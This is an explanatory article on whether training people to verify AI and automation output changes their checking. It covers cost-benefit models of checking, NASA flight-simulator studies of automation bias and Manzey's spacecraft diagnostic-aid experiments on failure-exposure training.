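# Does Training People to Verify AI Output Change Whether They Check It?

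## What counts as checking, and how it is measured

Verifying AI output means comparing it with evidence that could show it to be wrong, before acting on it. Examples include opening the study behind a chatbot's medical claim and running tests on generated code. Rereading an answer and finding it convincing doesn't count, because a well-written mistake can be just as convincing on a second reading. Psychologists have studied whether people verify computer advice since computers began advising pilots and plant operators.

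The companies that sell these systems make users responsible for checking the output. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, holds its business customers "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of output, and advises the public to keep a human in the loop for important work. Courts hold professionals to a similar duty. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, note that judges in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for AI-generated filings with fabricated citations, treating these as failures of professional verification rather than excusable tool errors. European law also relies on attentive users, who should catch some of the errors that other safeguards miss. So employers run courses, and software makers add warnings and explanations. Whether these measures change what people do and which errors they catch is a separate question.

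Blanchard and colleagues point out that correct and invented answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent, which leaves users with little to help them tell the two apart. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that better systems may make this harder, since their remaining errors appear among more convincing output.

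### The terms

A decision aid is any system, from a cockpit monitor to a chatbot, that gives a person alerts, diagnoses, answers or recommendations. Researchers have settled terms for the problems that arise when people use these aids.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Accepting an aid's output when it is wrong | A programmer accepts AI-written code that contains a security hole |
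| Under-reliance | Rejecting an aid's output when it is right | A doctor dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis |
| Appropriate reliance | Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones | The doctor follows the accurate diagnosis and overrules the mistaken one |
| Automation bias | Letting an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence | A loan officer reads the risk score and never opens the file |
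| Commission error | Following an aid's wrong recommendation | A nurse gives the dose the software proposes, though the chart shows it is too high |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the aid did not flag it | A pharmacist overlooks a drug interaction because no alert appeared |
| Complacency | Checking an automated system less than its known fallibility warrants | An operator glances once a shift at a sensor that fails every week |

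The programmer example comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, and the doctor example from *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), which proposes a way to test how organisations depend on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, not an attitude. A programmer can distrust a coding tool and still accept its output, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure reliance.

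Over-reliance can occur without automation bias. A lawyer who looks up a doubtful case, misreads the database entry and files the brief has accepted a wrong output despite searching for evidence. Automation bias and complacency are harder to separate. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats them as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central role.

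*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that most definitions of complacency require that a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Some researchers object that this is circular because the definition includes the failures that complacency is supposed to explain. Researchers can avoid this by comparing how often a person monitors the system with how often its track record warrants monitoring. But they then have to work out how much monitoring is enough, which depends on how much time and effort a check takes.

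### Four levels of evidence

Suppose a company trains its staff to verify AI output and wants to know whether the course worked. It could collect four kinds of evidence, each harder to get than the one before:

1. Knowledge that AI errs, from a quiz.
2. Stated intention or self-reported checking, from a survey about what staff will do or say they do.
3. Observed checking, from records made as the work happens, such as mouse clicks, source look-ups or test runs.
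4. Detection of seeded errors, which are mistakes that experimenters place in the aid's output. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that people identify as wrong.

Success on the quiz may not carry over to the survey, let alone to the work. Someone may know that chatbots invent citations and still think this one looks fine. Blanchard and colleagues describe two reasons users come to doubt an answer: something in it looks off, or it belongs to a category they know to be risky, such as figures, citations or medical guidance. When an error is fluent, nothing in the answer looks off. Knowing only that "AI makes mistakes" doesn't help users recognize a risky category, because it applies equally to every answer.

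What people say about checking is also weak evidence of what they do. They forget, they want to look conscientious, and some count rereading as a check. For example, Merritt and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure a person's tendency to complacency. To test it, they gave 475 online respondents hypothetical scenarios with a heavy workload and asked how often they would monitor an automated system. The test therefore compared one self-report with another. Merritt and colleagues write that actual monitoring, recorded for instance by eye tracking, would be stronger evidence.

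Records of behaviour have a different weakness. They can show that someone opened a source, but not whether they tested the claim against it. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of an assistant judging the claim that a sports drink improves performance in adults who seldom exercise. The only evidence is a trial in trained athletes, so the right response is to withhold judgment. One person opens the trial and asks whether its participants are the people the claim is about. Another opens it, sees a positive result and closes it. Both leave the same click in the log, but only the first has made a check, which Trattner defines as an attempt to apply the relevant test to the evidence. An honest attempt counts even if it reaches the wrong answer, but copying a correct answer from the assistant does not.

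Under that definition, a person can check an answer and still miss the error, so Blanchard and colleagues separate attempted from successful verification. A person can also reject a wrong answer without checking it, because of prior knowledge or a general distrust of the machine. A rise in the detection rate after training therefore does not establish that people check more, and researchers need to record the checking as well to show that. Even a person who suspects an error may still use the answer because a deadline is close.

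### Why lower acceptance is not enough

Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time. Before a course, staff accept 60% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. Afterwards, they accept 45% of the wrong answers and 75% of the right ones. The company could truthfully report that over-reliance fell by a quarter, even though staff also accepted fewer of the right answers.

| Per 100 answers | Before | After |
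|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 | 4.5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 | 5.5 |
| Right answers accepted | 81 | 67.5 |
| Right answers rejected | 9 | 22.5 |

Of every 100 answers, staff now reject 1.5 more wrong ones and 13.5 more correct ones than they did before the course. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers is still 30 percentage points, so they have become more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

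In this example, greater wariness is still worthwhile if accepting an error does more than nine times the harm of rejecting a correct answer, which is plausible in an operating theatre but unlikely when drafting a newsletter. The harm of rejecting a correct answer depends on what people do next. If they redo the work correctly by hand, they lose time, but if they replace the answer with a wrong one of their own, they add an error. Training that only makes people more suspicious also becomes less worthwhile as AI improves. With an aid that is right half the time, the same shift in percentages would lead people to reject 7.5 more errors and 7.5 more correct answers. With one that is right 99% of the time, they would reject 99 more correct answers for every extra error they rejected.

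Several common measures of reliance cannot show whether people spotted errors in an AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure reliance. The agreement fraction is how often people's decisions match the AI's advice, and the switch fraction is how often they change their answer after seeing it. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right. The accuracy of final decisions does, but it doesn't distinguish people who spotted an error from people who would have answered correctly anyway.

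A more detailed method has people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. When the person and the AI disagreed, researchers can count how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer despite wrong advice. However, answering before seeing the advice is also a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think first, so the method may change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

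### When a check is worth making

"Always verify" is advice that nobody can follow for every sentence, and it is not obvious that anyone should. For the user, a check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that the check finds the error, L the loss avoided by finding it (after the cost of repair), and c the cost of the check. Put p at 5%, d at 50% and L at 60 minutes of the user's time. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes, so only checks that take less than a minute and a half pay.

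Now suppose that an uncaught error also takes up 240 minutes of other people's time, for example because a colleague builds on the wrong figure or a client has to undo a decision. The total loss is then 300 minutes, and checks of up to 7.5 minutes are worth making when everyone's time is counted. A five-minute check would save the organisation time on average but take the user longer than it saves them, so a user who skips it is not necessarily lazy or misinformed.

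Cormac Herley made a related argument about computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argued that users who ignore security advice act rationally, because following it would burden them more than the direct losses it would prevent. For AI, *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) formally models the conflict between an employer and a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to the AI and how hard to check the result. In its illustrative case, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, while the institution bears only 0.3 of each unit of the worker's effort. Under such conditions, a worker can benefit from delegating and checking less while the institution loses, even if the worker has no bias or false belief.

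Whether people really reason this way is in dispute. Some researchers attribute over-reliance to cognitive bias or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people choose strategically, weighing the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. They point out that people rarely send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss. If people skip checks because the effort outweighs the benefit, a lesson will change little unless it alters one of the terms in the inequality. It could correct a mistaken p, raise d by teaching users where to look for errors, lower c with a quicker method, or show users that L is larger than they thought. A general warning can change only p, and helps only people who had underestimated it.

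Real checks also vary in length, and longer ones are more likely to find an error. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of having found an existing error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it, so the early minutes are the most productive. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate exceeds κ divided by the net time saved by catching an error. If κ is 5 minutes, a missed error wastes 600 minutes and a repair takes 10, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate: about 9 minutes when 5% of drafts are wrong and about 16 when 20% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an undetected error. In this model, then, someone who checks a more accurate aid less is not being complacent. A more accurate aid saves time, but the share of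 drafts with undetected errors stays the same until the aid's error rate falls below the threshold and checking is no longer worthwhile.

The calculation assumes that users know the error rate, but they act on what they believe it to be. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of when people should confirm an AI agent's steps, warns that optimistic benchmark figures can lead them to underestimate it. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes the error rate is 2% when it is 20% appears to save about 12 minutes per task but actually loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. Forming an accurate belief also takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

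### Isolating the effect of training

Researchers can attribute a change in checking to a course only if they compare the people who took it with people who did not. Staff who use an aid for a month learn how it behaves with or without a course, and the software may change during that month. Participants should be assigned at random, since people who volunteer for a class on AI errors may be the ones who already check. The untrained group should also spend as much time with the aid as the trained group, or the effect of practice may be mistaken for the effect of the course. Lijo adds that auditors measuring the errors that get through should examine both groups' finished work without knowing who had which treatment.

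Seeding an aid's output with known errors lets researchers compute a detection rate, which they can't do in ordinary use because nobody knows how many mistakes the aid made. Seeding also helps when mistakes are too rare to study: at a 5% error rate, a participant who handles 20 answers meets one on average. Ibrahim and colleagues propose controlled studies of this kind, with a record of who verifies, because fluent output makes it hard to tell quality from correctness. Too many seeded errors will make participants doubt the aid and check more than they would in ordinary use. The errors have to be as plausible as real ones and sit among enough right answers to reveal the drawbacks of any new caution, such as rejecting good output.

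The delay between training and testing also matters, because a test on the afternoon of the course would miss changes that come with later experience of the assistant. Trattner models a person's belief in an assistant's reliability as a weighted average of what they were told and what they have since seen. Suppose a course teaches that the assistant is right 90% of the time, and a trainee gives this as much weight as ten answers of experience. After twenty correct answers in a row, the trainee's estimate is (10 × 0.9 + 20) / 30, or about 97%. The believed error rate has fallen from 10% to about 3%. With d at 50% and L at 60 minutes, the longest check that seems worthwhile falls from three minutes to one. Even if the 90% figure is exactly right, about one trainee in eight would get twenty correct answers in their first twenty.

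Trattner wants the delayed test to come months later and without the assistant, because the theory is about what people can still judge by themselves. To measure whether people still verify AI output, a study instead has to leave the assistant in place and avoid reminding anyone to check.

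## Students and pilots told to verify a flight computer

In the late 1990s, NASA's Ames Research Center sponsored experiments on people who flew a simulator with help from a computer they knew could make mistakes. Evidence that could reveal those mistakes was always on the same screen. *Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report on the project, describes how often students followed the computer anyway and whether telling them to verify made a difference.

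### A fallible aid beside accurate gauges

The students had several jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, a task that never paused and took most of their attention. They also watched their aircraft on a map and pressed a red or blue button whenever it passed a triangle of that colour, as if reporting their position by radio. Finally, they monitored a set of gauges. When a pointer drifted into the red, they had ten seconds to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if three gauges were in the red at the same time.

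A monitoring aid in the corner of the screen announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned students that the aid might miss an event or give faulty information. The gauges and the map were always accurate, and the researchers told students this too.

Eighty undergraduates took part in the first study, half with the aid and half without. After ten minutes of practice, each flew for a little over an hour and faced 100 events. For students with the aid, the researchers planted twelve errors. The aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong directive six times.

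On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The report also gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but a mean of 2.44 misses works out to 59%, which agrees with the error rate that the trade publication Aviation Today gave in 2000 when it covered the published study. Any button press counted as noticing an event, even the wrong one, so these figures measure whether students noticed the events, not whether they responded correctly.

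Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although a gauge or the map contradicted each one. Of the 39 students in that analysis, one followed none of the six and nine followed all of them.

Students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and lost about two on the events it missed and four on those where it was wrong. But a student who copied the aid blindly would have scored 88. The aided students corrected 5.6 of its twelve errors but responded incorrectly to five events that it had announced correctly, so an hour of human supervision with perfect instruments added almost nothing to the total.

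### Doubt without checking

Ignorance does not explain these results. Every student with the aid recalled afterwards that the gauges were accurate. The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81% for announcing events and 82% for giving correct directives. The true figure for each was 94%, so they thought the aid made about three times as many mistakes as it did.

That belief should have made checking more attractive, by the reasoning in the previous section. Looking at an infallible gauge was almost certain to expose a wrong directive, and it required only a moment away from the joystick. The students' stake in avoiding errors is less clear. They took part for course credit, and Skitka describes no penalty for mistakes, so some may have decided that even a glance wasn't worth the effort.

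Students who estimated that the aid had given more wrong directives did, however, make fewer commission errors, with a correlation of −0.44. (The report's text describes this relationship backwards, as if the students with the most faith in the aid had made the fewest errors.) The students gave their estimates after flying, and anyone who had caught several wrong directives would naturally have reported more of them, so doubt may have led to checking or resulted from it. Commission errors correlated more strongly, at 0.66, with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

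That doesn't show whether the students looked at the gauges and sided with the aid, or never looked. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave other students hypothetical emergencies with all the evidence laid out. In one, 70 students imagined hearing a bang in flight and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to an airport.

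Students' choices averaged 0.01, where following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. There was also no general preference for the computer in scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator acted before consulting the gauges, rather than weighing the readings and dismissing them.

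This evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded where the simulator students looked, and the scenarios were untimed and involved no joystick. In the car and power plant scenarios, people also leaned towards acting when only one source indicated that action was needed, whether that source was the computer or a gauge. In the simulator, the aid always recommended doing something, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or something else. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting more than deference to a computer.

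### Could verify, must verify

If people make mistakes because they don't check, telling them to check should help. The second simulator study tested this with 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

The study varied the crew size (one or two people), the training (three kinds) and whether a prompt appeared on the screen. It used all twelve combinations, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each measure separately. All the crews were told that the aid was good but imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. Even the comparison group had therefore received a general warning, and the study measured what further instruction added.

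| Training | What the crews heard | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Could verify | They could check directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 (64%) |
| Must verify | They must check every directive | 3.31 (55%) |
| Over-reliance explained | They must check every directive; people tend to over-rely on such aids, making omission and commission errors, which they can avoid in specified ways | 2.59 (43%) |

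According to Skitka, crews given the explanation of over-reliance made reliably fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. They followed a third fewer wrong directives than the "could verify" crews. The "must verify" and "could verify" crews did not differ reliably in commission errors.

The explanation's advantage over "could verify" is better supported than its advantage over a bare "must verify". Assuming 32 crews in each group, the standard deviations in the report make the first gap about three times its standard error. The second is only about one and a half times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The figures also leave open whether a bare "must verify" helps, since they are compatible with both no effect and a reduction of more than one error in six.

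Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside each directive, with no detectable effect. The word appeared with right and wrong directives alike, as a standing disclaimer accompanies every chatbot answer, so it didn't show crews which directives to check. With 48 crews in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit but would probably have detected a large one.

A second person didn't help either, as crews of two did no better or worse than people flying alone. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and had a sheet of multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka had considered that a partner might double the chance of spotting a problem, or that each person might rely on the other to monitor. A parallel NASA study also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

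No measure detectably reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, even though the explanation of over-reliance included advice to watch the gauges even when the aid was silent. A directive gives a crew a cue to check, but to avoid omission errors a crew had to keep scanning the gauges unprompted for the whole flight while also following a moving target. The journal version by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reports the same split between the two kinds of error. If training had also cut omissions by a third, the difference would have been about 0.6 of an error, and a study with groups of 32 crews would more likely than not have been too small to detect it.

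More checking could plausibly explain the drop in commission errors, but the researchers counted only errors and did not directly observe whether crews looked at the gauges. Their outcome measures in this study also leave out correct directives that crews ignored, so the crews may only have become warier, like the staff in the earlier company course example. Students who had just heard that people wrongly follow computers could also guess what the experimenter hoped to see. Some may have tried harder for that reason, in a way that would not last on an ordinary working day.

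### Pilots who remembered a fire

Kathleen Mosier, who also worked on the student experiments, led a study of airline-type flights with professional pilots trained on "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. These pilots had more flying experience than the students and more at stake. According to Aviation Today, the alerting system announced a nonexistent engine fire on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

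The same pilots answered on a questionnaire afterwards that such an alert was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So they knew the rule they had just broken. The rest of their training may partly explain this, since Aviation Today points out that instructors had taught pilots to trust the computer as well as their instruments.

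Some pilots also "remembered" supporting cues that had never appeared. When they explained their decisions, they described the signs expected in a real fire. This is a bigger problem for self-reports of checking than forgetfulness or a wish to look good. A pilot who sincerely recalls seeing confirmation will report having verified the alert, and an interviewer without a recording of the flight has no reason to doubt it.

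Mosier and colleagues also imposed accountability demands on some of the pilots to test whether this would make them more careful, but it made no significant difference to performance. In a later analysis of the same data, however, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

The finding doesn't establish that employers should instil a sense of responsibility, because the researchers could assign the demands at random, but not the feeling. Conscientious pilots may both feel responsible and check more, and the one attempt to create accountability from outside had failed. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility also made more errors, but that feeling wasn't randomly assigned either. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of automation bias in AI-based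 hiring, cites another flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or for the accuracy of decisions did reduce the bias, so what people are accountable for may matter more than whether they are accountable at all.

### Reduction and prevention

A decade after the crew study, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also reported that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. The flight studies support this second conclusion, because in them professional pilots shut down a healthy engine and student pairs did no better than students alone.

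Crews who had been given the explanation of over-reliance still followed 43% of the wrong directives, minutes after learning about that very mistake and with accurate gauges in front of them. Crews who had been told only that they could verify followed 64%. These numbers fit the 2010 verdict, which means that over-reliance was not "prevented" by training, not that training has no effect. *Check the box!* also fits the numbers when it cites the same study as evidence that people do better when they learn about automation bias and are encouraged to verify.

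A one-third drop in the number of wrong directives people follow may easily justify a few minutes of instruction if each error causes only a minor delay. But if a wrong directive leads people to shut down a working engine, a safeguard that fails four times in ten needs others behind it. Skitka called the training results "preliminary" and encouraging, and urged designers to build systems that push operators to consult several sources before they decide. Her scenario studies support that approach, because the preference for the computer disappeared once people could see the competing evidence.

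It is uncertain how far the one-third reduction would carry over to a workplace. The crews were students, their practice session lasted five minutes, and the test followed at once. No test a month later checked whether the effect had lasted through a long run of correct directives. The first study's aid also made an error about every five and a half minutes, far more often than equipment in an airliner, which should have helped to keep students alert. But the training was also very light. The crews heard an explanation of over-reliance, whereas operators in later experiments saw an aid fail while they were learning to use it.

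## Operators who saw a diagnostic aid fail during training

Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist at the Berlin Institute of Technology, and his colleagues tested failure exposure, a kind of training in which people experience an aid's errors instead of only being told that errors occur. They warned all participants that the aid could be wrong, so comparing the groups shows what experiencing a failure adds to a warning. Their software also logged which evidence each person opened, which let them observe checking directly. In the NASA simulator studies, researchers had to infer checking from mistakes.

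### A spacecraft with hidden readings

The participants ran AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its five subsystems normally keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits automatically. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a version with nine possible malfunctions, such as a blocked valve, a leak or a defective sensor. When one occurs, the operator has to work out the cause and send the matching repair order. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the order is wrong, the warning light stays red and the operator has to continue the manual control until sending the right one.

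An aid called AFIRA announces each fault and names a cause. Some versions also list what the operator should do, and the most automated version carries out those steps once the operator confirms the diagnosis. Meanwhile, operators also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon as fast as possible whenever it appears. These extra tasks matter because, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

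Operators must click to see the tank levels, flow rates and history graphs that could expose a wrong diagnosis, which then appear for ten seconds. Each malfunction has its own symptoms, so the researchers could list the readings needed to confirm or refute each diagnosis. Most diagnoses require two to four readings. The hardest also require intervening in the system and watching how it responds. An operator who opens three of four necessary readings before sending the repair order scores 75%.

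The researchers kept a longer list of readings that were useful but not necessary, and the choice of list affects the conclusion. In one experiment, people working with a reliable aid opened fewer of the useful readings as the session went on, while their checking of the necessary ones stayed at about 93.5%. They had mostly learned which readings they could skip, but a simple count of clicks would have made them look increasingly complacent.

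### Missed alarms and false diagnoses

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), summarise the group's first training experiment, which Manzey, Bahner and Hüper reported in 2006. Some participants saw the aid give false diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might fail. In a later test, the first group cross-checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the readings more often when the aid reported no fault. They had apparently learned to doubt its diagnoses but still assumed that it would report every fault.

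This last result came from an exploratory analysis, so Bahner and colleagues ran a new experiment with the opposite kind of failure. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for ignoring the instructions. All the students practised on ten faults. The aid announced all ten to half the students, but failed to announce two to the other half. To make sure the second group noticed these failures, an experimenter had them record every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit. Every diagnosis the aid gave in training was correct.

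The students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

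Students who had experienced missed alarms during training opened about a third more readings when nothing seemed wrong, and far fewer of them overlooked the first unannounced fault. The percentages are consistent with 2 of 11 overlooking it, compared with 8 of 10 in the other group. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance alone would produce a gap that large in the predicted direction less than one time in a hundred.

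The gap had almost closed by the second unannounced fault, because the other students had by then experienced a missed alarm too. Their improvement is a second piece of evidence that exposure to failure helps, and it came after a single failure with no accompanying lesson. The students who had experienced missed alarms in training did no better on the second fault than on the first, which suggests that the second was not simply easier to spot.

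Training with missed alarms did not detectably help students reject the false diagnosis. About 74% of them followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group. The two groups had also checked earlier diagnoses to a similar extent, opening about 60% of the relevant readings. The experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Still, the result mirrors the one from 2006, when false diagnoses in training made people check the aid's diagnoses but did not make them check for faults when the aid was silent.

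Bahner and colleagues regard this specificity as desirable, since operators should match their trust in each function of an aid to that function's reliability. The students had watched the aid miss two faults in ten and misdiagnose none, so they had good reason to look out for missed faults but no new reason to doubt its diagnoses. Muir and Moray (1996) had found instead that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another.

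This specificity, however, makes more work for trainers. Bahner and colleagues recommend that a course include failures of every function that operators use. That is feasible for AFIRA, which can miss a fault or misdiagnose one, but it would be much harder for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. If people learn equally narrow lessons from a chatbot's failures, someone who has caught it inventing a citation may still accept its arithmetic without checking.

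### One early failure

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) examined how long the effect of a failure lasts. Eighty-eight engineering students spent about four hours learning to diagnose seven faults without an aid and had to pass a test on another day. They then practised briefly with a diagnostic aid that was always right. The researchers told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses.

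Half the students received a false diagnosis for the first fault of the experimental session. All the students then received either five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a final false one. The researchers had told them all to expect five half-hour blocks, so none of them knew when the session would end. The table shows how many students followed the final false diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
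|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| All students | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A single earlier failure cut commission errors by more than three quarters. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only eleven errors. According to an exact test on these counts, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in twenty if the earlier failure made no difference.

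Nearly all of the benefit appeared in the short sessions. After twenty correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by one person. The protection may wear off, but part of the narrowing comes from the students with no earlier failure, who made fewer errors in the long sessions than in the short ones. With 22 people in each condition, both changes could be due to chance. So the error counts are reasonable evidence that a failure protects people for the next half hour, but weak evidence about whether it does so for the next two hours.

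The click records are more informative about the longer period. In the two-hour sessions, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings when the aid was right, compared with 92.0% for those who had not, so they skipped about a third as many. The difference did not detectably shrink over the four blocks, and the more thorough students did not take detectably longer to decide.

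### Trust and learned carelessness

The students' checking stayed high throughout, while their trust in the aid fell and then recovered. They rated their trust on a ten-point scale before each block, in a questionnaire that also asked about other parts of the system to disguise its purpose. Ratings dropped sharply after the early failure and took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover. A company that surveyed its staff's trust after such an exercise might wrongly conclude that the training's effect had worn off.

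Reichenbach and colleagues had expected two feedback loops to shape both trust and checking. In one, correct advice raises trust, and people put less effort into checking. Because the aid is usually right, the skipped checks have no bad consequences, which encourages people to skip more. Other researchers call this learned carelessness. It should be strongest with a very reliable aid, since someone can skip checks for a long time before anything goes wrong. In the other, a failure lowers trust and makes people check more. Reichenbach and colleagues expected one failure to have a much stronger effect than one success.

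The evidence for the effect of failures is stronger than the evidence for learned carelessness. Among students who had not seen the aid fail, trust rose with each block of correct diagnoses, but they did not check the necessary readings significantly less. Students who had seen twenty correct diagnoses made no more commission errors than those who had seen five.

Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually build up over months and years at work. Their 2012 article reports on the same 88 students, so it does not independently confirm that the extra checking lasts. The programmers in a later section became more careful after a coding agent visibly failed, but only briefly.

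### Looking without taking in

In the Berlin experiments, opening more of the evidence often would not have stopped people from accepting wrong diagnoses, so failing to open it does not fully explain their errors.

Manzey and colleagues compared 42 students who had an aid with 14 who diagnosed every fault themselves. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then wrong about one. Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard, as 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified it correctly. Yet 11 of the 18 who went wrong had opened every reading needed to check the diagnosis, and sent the wrong repair order even though the readings on their screens contradicted it.

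Students who caught the error had spent more time on each reading than they did when the aid was right, while those who missed it had kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues proposed that the misses came from a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people keep checking but stop paying attention to what the check shows. They compare it to inattentional blindness, which is failing to notice something one is looking at. But timing alone cannot establish this explanation, because anyone who notices a mismatch will naturally spend longer on it.

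For the 88 students, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected the final false diagnosis. They asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings related to one another. By comparing the answers with the click records, they found three routes to the eleven commission errors:

- Incomplete checking: six students had not opened all the necessary readings.
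- Looking without taking in: four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed.
- Discounting contrary evidence: one student had opened them all, reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Three of the four students who had looked at the readings without taking them in said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's false diagnosis implied. The flow was in fact much too low. Their reports resemble those of the airline pilots who "remembered" signs of a fire that had never appeared. By contrast, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked.

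Inattention is one possible explanation, but the students may instead have misread the figure because the diagnosis shaped what they expected to see, or accepted the diagnosis first and then inferred what they must have seen. Manzey and colleagues consider a biased reading unlikely because the students were well trained and the evidence unequivocally contradicted the aid. Four people are too few to show which explanation is correct.

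Only one student knowingly overrode the evidence, which fits Skitka's conclusion that people rarely weigh the readings and then side with the computer. But some people in the Berlin records consulted the readings and learned nothing from them, and Skitka's account leaves this group out.

More checking can help with only the first of these routes. Requiring staff to open the source before accepting an answer would help those who had not opened it, but not those who already open every source out of habit. These people need a check that requires a comparison, such as writing down the flow rate and the value that the diagnosis predicts. Someone who sees the conflict and still follows the aid needs a reason to believe the reading instead.

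It is unclear how much of the benefit of an early failure came from extra checking. Even if all six students with incomplete checks were in the half that had met no earlier failure, complete checking would still have left that half with three errors. Meeting a failure may also have made students read more attentively, but Reichenbach and colleagues do not report separately how students with and without an earlier failure came to make their errors.

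People also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. In the experiment with 42 aided students, people completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system. The drop for the hardest faults was largest with the most automated aid. Its users generally opened the readings but skipped the interventions, perhaps because the aid had done all such work for them once they confirmed a diagnosis. This pattern is consistent with people weighing the effort of a check against its benefit, although every participant had been explicitly warned to check.

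### Favourable conditions

The experiments made checking unusually easy. Participants had spent hours learning to diagnose the faults on their own, and those who worked without an aid got about nine in ten right. There were only seven or nine possible faults. Participants could find the evidence for testing a diagnosis on the same screen, a few clicks away, and the researchers had worked out in advance exactly which readings were necessary. A manager reading an AI-written market analysis has no such list of what to check, may not know where to find contrary evidence, and may lack the knowledge to recognise it.

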